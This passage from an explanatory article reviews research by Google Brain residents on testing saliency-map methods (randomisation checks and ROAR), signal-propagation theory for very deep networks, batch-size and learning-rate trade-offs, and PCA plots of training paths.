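| Gradient | Measures each pixel's effect on the class score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their effect on the score | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |
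| Guided Backprop | Discards negative values while calculating the gradient | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Failed |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. They did change in the label test, but they still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, even though the network had learned nothing about zeros. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

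Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single 3 × 3 filter to explain why edges can show up in the gradient even when the parameters are random. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, their states differ, which changes the gradient.

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape remains visible after any randomisation. The signs of the other values become random, because a random gradient is as likely to be negative as positive. On Inception v3, the bird in the test photograph was therefore still visible in the maps after randomisation, and the rank correlation between the maps before and after stayed high when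 signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. A program that scrambled a network's parameters into a pattern of noise would pass both tests without explaining anything.

### Removing pixels and retraining

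It is harder to test whether the pixels that a map marks as important really matter. The obvious check is to blank them out and see whether accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on pictures full of blanks, so the blanks alone may lower its accuracy.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because blanked-out pixels are unfamiliar to it. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures were blanked out at random, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same share of blanks reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the unfamiliar blanks. The paper lists Sara Hooker under Google Brain without a residency footnote, so it may not be a resident paper, but it tests several of the methods Adebayo had tested.

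Hooker and colleagues call their benchmark ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the result. They did this five times for each setting and averaged the accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and according to an edge filter.

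| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy with the top 90% removed |
|---|---|
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |

The three common methods at the bottom did worse than random removal, and the same happened on collections of bird and food photographs. Hooker and colleagues wrote that this held at every level of removal, but in their figures, Guided Backprop beat random removal on all three collections by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

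The two successful methods make 15 noisy copies of a picture and calculate a map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, was no better than a single map and often worse. Squaring a single map helped only slightly, so the gain came from combining squaring with averaging. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the gain was so large.

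ROAR and the randomisation tests give conflicting results about which methods are good. The plain gradient passed Adebayo's tests but did worse than random in ROAR. Guided Backprop failed Adebayo's tests, yet VarGrad built on it gave the best ranking on the bird photographs, cutting accuracy to 5.20%, compared with 38.12% for random removal.

### Objections to the tests

Part of VarGrad's success may come from the benchmark itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. Consistent with this, Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can probably compensate for scattered gaps more easily than for a missing patch. A method could then score well by marking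 solid patches, even if it was less accurate about which pixels the original network had used. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, so ROAR tests where the useful information in a picture lies more directly than it tests how a particular network uses that information.

The main objection to Adebayo's tests is that the outcome depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images can make a method look insensitive to the network, so some failures are due more to the test images than to the methods. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that digit, and correct maps of the two would then look alike.

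That is a serious problem for conclusions drawn from MNIST. It matters less for Guided Backprop, which also failed on ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues could cite separate theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input picture. Adebayo's group also presented their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular uses, and said they did not intend "a verdict on existing methods".

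Whether a method passes or fails also depends on how one measures similarity, as the disagreement over signs had already shown. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some measures separated maps from before and after randomisation even though the maps looked very similar to the eye. Nobody has established which measure best matches what a person would conclude from the map.

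Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. Randomising the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Randomising every block of the network clearly changed the example maps.

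## Theory and measurement of how networks train

A neural network starts with random weights, which training must adjust to make the network useful. In very deep networks, training often makes no progress. Some residents worked on theory that predicts when this happens, while others ran large experiments on the settings that control training.

### How far a signal travels

*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) shows how deep a network can be before its random starting values make it untrainable. Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, whom a footnote identifies as residents, wrote it with Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Google.

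They studied fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before, plus a constant called a bias. The initialisation draws the weights at random with variance σ_w² divided by the width of the layer, and the biases with variance σ_b². In a very wide layer, each sum contains so many small random contributions that it follows a bell curve centred on zero. Only the variance of the curve is left to work out, and it changes from layer to layer by a fixed rule:

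$$q^{l}=\sigma_w^2\int \mathcal{D}z\;\phi\big(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\big)^2+\sigma_b^2$$

Here q^l is the variance in layer l, and the integral averages over a standard bell curve. Each unit applies the function φ to its sum. In this case φ is tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. After a few layers the variance settles at a constant value, q*.

A network also has to keep different inputs apart. A similar rule gives the correlation between the signals from two inputs. When the correlation is close to 1, each layer multiplies the remaining gap (1 minus the correlation) by

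$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\int \mathcal{D}z\;\big[\phi'\big(\sqrt{q^{*}}\,z\big)\big]^2$$

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is below 1, the network is in what Schoenholz and colleagues call the ordered phase: the gap shrinks until the last layers can't tell any two inputs apart. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs drift apart.

In the ordered phase, the gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every −1/ln(χ) layers, a number called the depth scale. For χ = 0.95, the depth scale is about 19.5 layers, so a gap of 0.1 falls to 0.0006 after 100 layers. The depth scale is about 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99 and infinite for χ = 1.

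Training relies on gradients that travel backwards through the same layers, and each layer multiplies their squared size by χ. With χ = 0.95, 240 layers shrink the squared size by a factor of about 220,000. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in real 240-layer networks and found that their sizes fell or grew exponentially, as predicted.

They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many weight variances. Networks could be trained up to a depth of about six depth scales, which for χ = 0.95 would be 117 layers. This limit followed the predicted curve on both data sets, with two training algorithms and for different lengths of training. The theory gives only the shape of the curve. The factor of six comes from the experiments, and the researchers had no explanation for it.

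Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, sends two copies of the same input through different sets of units. The copies no longer match, so the depth scale is finite at every setting. Switching off just 1% of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the theory still predicted which networks would train.

These results concern whether a network can learn its training examples. The networks that trained successfully classified all of them correctly, but only 55% of new CIFAR-10 images. The theory also didn't cover convolutional networks or rectified linear units, a very common choice for φ with no upper limit.

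### Ten thousand layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks. Lechao Xiao and Yasaman Bahri worked on it as residents. Schoenholz was again a co-author, but this paper has no residency footnote for him.

Setting χ to 1 keeps the average size of a signal steady, but this is not enough at extreme depths. An ordinary random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and this imbalance compounds over thousands of layers. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every length. On MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 updates, while one with ordinary random weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

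If the random weights in a convolutional network are spread evenly over the nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, every layer blends each location with its neighbours. After enough layers, only patterns that are uniform across the image remain. Such networks could still memorise the CIFAR-10 training images, but their test accuracy fell as they got deeper, to about 70% at 2,048 layers.

Delta-orthogonal initialisation deals with both problems. It sets the eight outer positions of every filter to zero and puts a random orthogonal matrix at the centre, which mixes the channels (the outputs of the previous layer's filters) at each location. At the start, no layer mixes neighbouring locations, but training can change the outer weights.

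With this method Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers, and each took about the same number of passes through the data. They used no residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and no batch normalisation, which rescales signals during training. Very deep networks had previously needed aids like these. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

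The 10,000-layer network's 82% accuracy is poor for CIFAR-10. DenseNet, the human design that Zoph and Le had tried to match, was above 96%. Part of the shortfall came from shrinking the images early to save computation. A network of only 50 layers that skipped this step reached 89.90%, about as good as any tanh network the researchers could find. In their experiments, accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, so the 10,000-layer network was impressive as a test of the theory but gave no practical reason to build networks that deep. The researchers concluded that residual connections and batch normalisation probably help a network learn better solutions, as well as making it trainable.

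Researchers are still extending the theory. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) applies it to transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and predicts which initialisations will stop a 60-layer model from learning. The test covered only two initialisations of each kind, but those predicted to fail did. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) applies similar calculations to transformers that replace the usual normalisation step with a tanh-like function. Gradients grow much faster with depth in these models, which helps explain why they need careful tuning.

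### Trading learning rate for batch size

Training a network involves choosing a batch size and a learning rate. Each update estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move. Smaller batches give noisier estimates. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training so that the parameters settle.

Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, argued that what has to fall is the noise. Samuel Smith and Pieter-Jan Kindermans, both residents, contributed equally to the paper. Their measure of the noise is

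$$g\approx\frac{\epsilon N}{B(1-m)}$$

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. The momentum m sets how much of the previous updates' direction carries over into the next. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 128 and a momentum of 0.9 give g ≈ 391. Dividing the learning rate by five lowers g to 78, and so does raising the batch size to 640. The approximation holds only while the batch is a small part of the data, and Smith and colleagues suggest going back to lowering the learning rate once it reaches about a tenth.

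They tested this on CIFAR-10 with schedules that all made the same number of passes through the data. Each row below adds a change to the row above, and the accuracy is the median of five runs.

| Schedule | Updates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate in steps | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Raise the batch size instead | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Start with five times the learning rate and batch size | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
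| Raise momentum from 0.9 to 0.98, with a larger starting batch | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The last two schedules capped the batch size at 5,120 and lowered the learning rate once they reached that cap. Making fewer updates doesn't reduce the total computation, because the network still processes each image the same number of times. But many processors can share a large batch, so training finishes sooner.

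On half a pod of Google's TPU chips, ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet in under 45 minutes with batches of 8,192. Smith and colleagues then used the whole pod and doubled the batch size after the first 30 of 90 passes through the data, reaching the same accuracy in under 30 minutes. Training with batches of 16,384 and twice the learning rate from the start took 22 minutes but reached only 75.0%.

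This is weaker evidence for the formula than the CIFAR-10 runs. The time saved came from using twice as many chips for the last 60 passes. Doubling the batch also only halves the noise, while the original schedule cuts it tenfold at that point, so most of the reduction presumably still came from lowering the learning rate.

### How large a batch is useful

The formula describes how to swap one setting for another, but it doesn't predict how far larger batches will keep speeding up training. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured that directly in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. Two of the six authors, Jaehoon Lee and Joseph Antognini, did the work as residents. The study covers 168,160 trained models across 35 workloads, each a combination of network, data set and training algorithm.

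For each workload, Shallue and colleagues fixed a target error and counted the updates needed to reach it at each batch size. They retuned the learning rate and, where it applied, the momentum and the learning-rate schedule for each batch size. In the image experiments, they did 100 training runs per batch size, not counting runs that broke down, and kept the one that reached the target in the fewest updates. For three of the text workloads, they did 50 runs per batch size.

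All the plotted workloads showed the same three regimes. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed. Then the returns diminish, and eventually a larger batch no longer reduces the number of updates. The batch sizes at which these changes happen vary widely. Perfect halving ended at 16 for one workload and 8,192 for another, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. The training algorithm also strongly affects where halving ends. For a small network on CIFAR-10, it ended at 16 without momentum and at 256 with it.

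A popular rule is to double the learning rate whenever the batch size doubles, and another is to multiply it by the square root of two. The study found that neither rule held across all workloads, and that in some cases the best learning rate, adjusted for momentum, fell as the batch grew. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Smith and colleagues, who changed the batch size partway through a schedule that already worked, but it casts doubt on their ImageNet comparison. The run that scored 75.0% used a doubled learning rate that nobody had tuned for the larger batch, so poor tuning may explain some of the 1.1-point shortfall.

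Shallue and colleagues gave the same explanation for much of an older dispute over whether large batches produce worse networks. Some groups that reported this effect had tuned the learning rate for one batch size and used a rule to set it for the others, which favours the size they tuned. Others had trained with the same number of passes through the data for every batch size, which gives networks trained with small batches more updates. When the number of updates is fixed instead, networks trained with large batches process more data and do better. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches are inherently harmful, although ResNet-50 needed extra protection against overfitting to reach the target error with batches above 16,384.

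They also listed weaknesses in their method. They chose by hand which range of settings to search, and they searched again over a revised range for batch sizes that missed the target. The results describe the best of 100 runs, which may be much better than a typical run.

Comparisons like these depend on differences of about one percentage point, and a small mistake can change accuracy by that much. Antognini has described one from his own residency, when a network reached 74% accuracy instead of the expected 75%. The cause was a missing weight-decay term, which would have pulled the parameters slightly towards zero at each update. A gap of that size would be easy to mistake for an effect of batch size. The comparison might still be valid if the bug affected every run, but the conclusion could be wrong if it affected only one side.

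### Batch size in language models

Developers of language models now often raise the batch size during training, and recent work supports the residents' basic idea but revises how much to raise the batch size in place of a given cut in the learning rate. In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple case, linear regression with plain gradient descent, that doubling the batch size works about as well as halving the learning rate. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. Under their theory, a schedule for Adam should double the batch size and divide the learning rate by √2 wherever the original schedule would halve the learning rate.

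On models of 150 to 600 million parameters, this matched the usual schedule with about 36% fewer sequential steps. The theory also predicts that growing batches faster than this makes training unstable. Keeping the learning rate constant and quadrupling the batch exceeds that limit, and the most aggressive schedules they tried did worse. Still, Smith and colleagues found that a constant learning rate worked with Adam on CIFAR-10, and *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) reports that it can work for a language model of 50 million parameters if the batch schedule is well designed. The constant-rate version may therefore be workable but fragile.

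All these methods fail if the batch gets too large. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found this limit by training saved copies of two partly trained language models for another 2 billion tokens (word pieces) at different batch sizes. The largest batch that did no harm was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents. Raising the batch size as this limit rose took 43% fewer updates and gave a slightly better model. An older formula based on gradient noise underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude, so measuring the limit, as Shallue and colleagues did, still seems safer than calculating it.

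Shallue and colleagues found no consistent effect of data-set size on the largest useful batch. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier measurements in which the largest useful batch grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so ten times the data allows a batch about three times as large. But Shallue and colleagues varied the pool of examples while keeping the target error the same, whereas the newer rule describes longer training. The two results can both be right if the largest useful batch grows during training, as Merrill and colleagues found.

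The learning-rate rules remain approximate too. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that the square-root rule beats the linear one for language models, but tuning by hand still gave better results at the smallest batch size.

### Plotting the path of training

Antognini's other resident paper was about how to visualize training. A network's parameters can be treated as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and each update moves that point. Researchers often plot its path with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points along the path vary most. The plots tend to show smooth curves, with most of the variation in two directions, as if training followed a simple route.

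Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a path with no direction at all looks much the same. They built on a 2017 paper about the evolution of influenza, correcting several errors in its argument. In a long random walk through a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th component accounts for this share of the variance:

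$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the random walk's variance and the second for 15%, or 76% together. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round the first figure to 60% and the total to 80%. After t of n steps, the walk's position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Plotting two such waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve. For the first two components it is a parabola, because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1.

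Random steps produce this tidy picture because, in a space with so many dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to one another. The walk practically never doubles back, so the distance between two points on it depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same shape.

When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted ResNet-50 from the middle of its training on ImageNet, the curves strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component took an even larger share of the variance, as in a walk with a steady drift. So a smooth curve, or a large share of variance in two components, is not evidence that training follows a simple path. The resemblance doesn't mean that training is random either, since this network reached 71.46% accuracy. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) compares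 the directions of ResNet-50's parameters at different times and finds much more repetition than in a random walk.

Researchers now use the result to check their own plots. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that apparent turning points can be artefacts of PCA, and accepts a trend in its plots only because a separate measure of the models' errors agrees. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), on compressing text for language models, compares each measured path with random walks with the same step sizes. For models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed only 11% to 18% fewer dimensions than the random ones, so most of their apparent simplicity could be an artefact. At 8 billion parameters, the real path needed more dimensions than the random walk.
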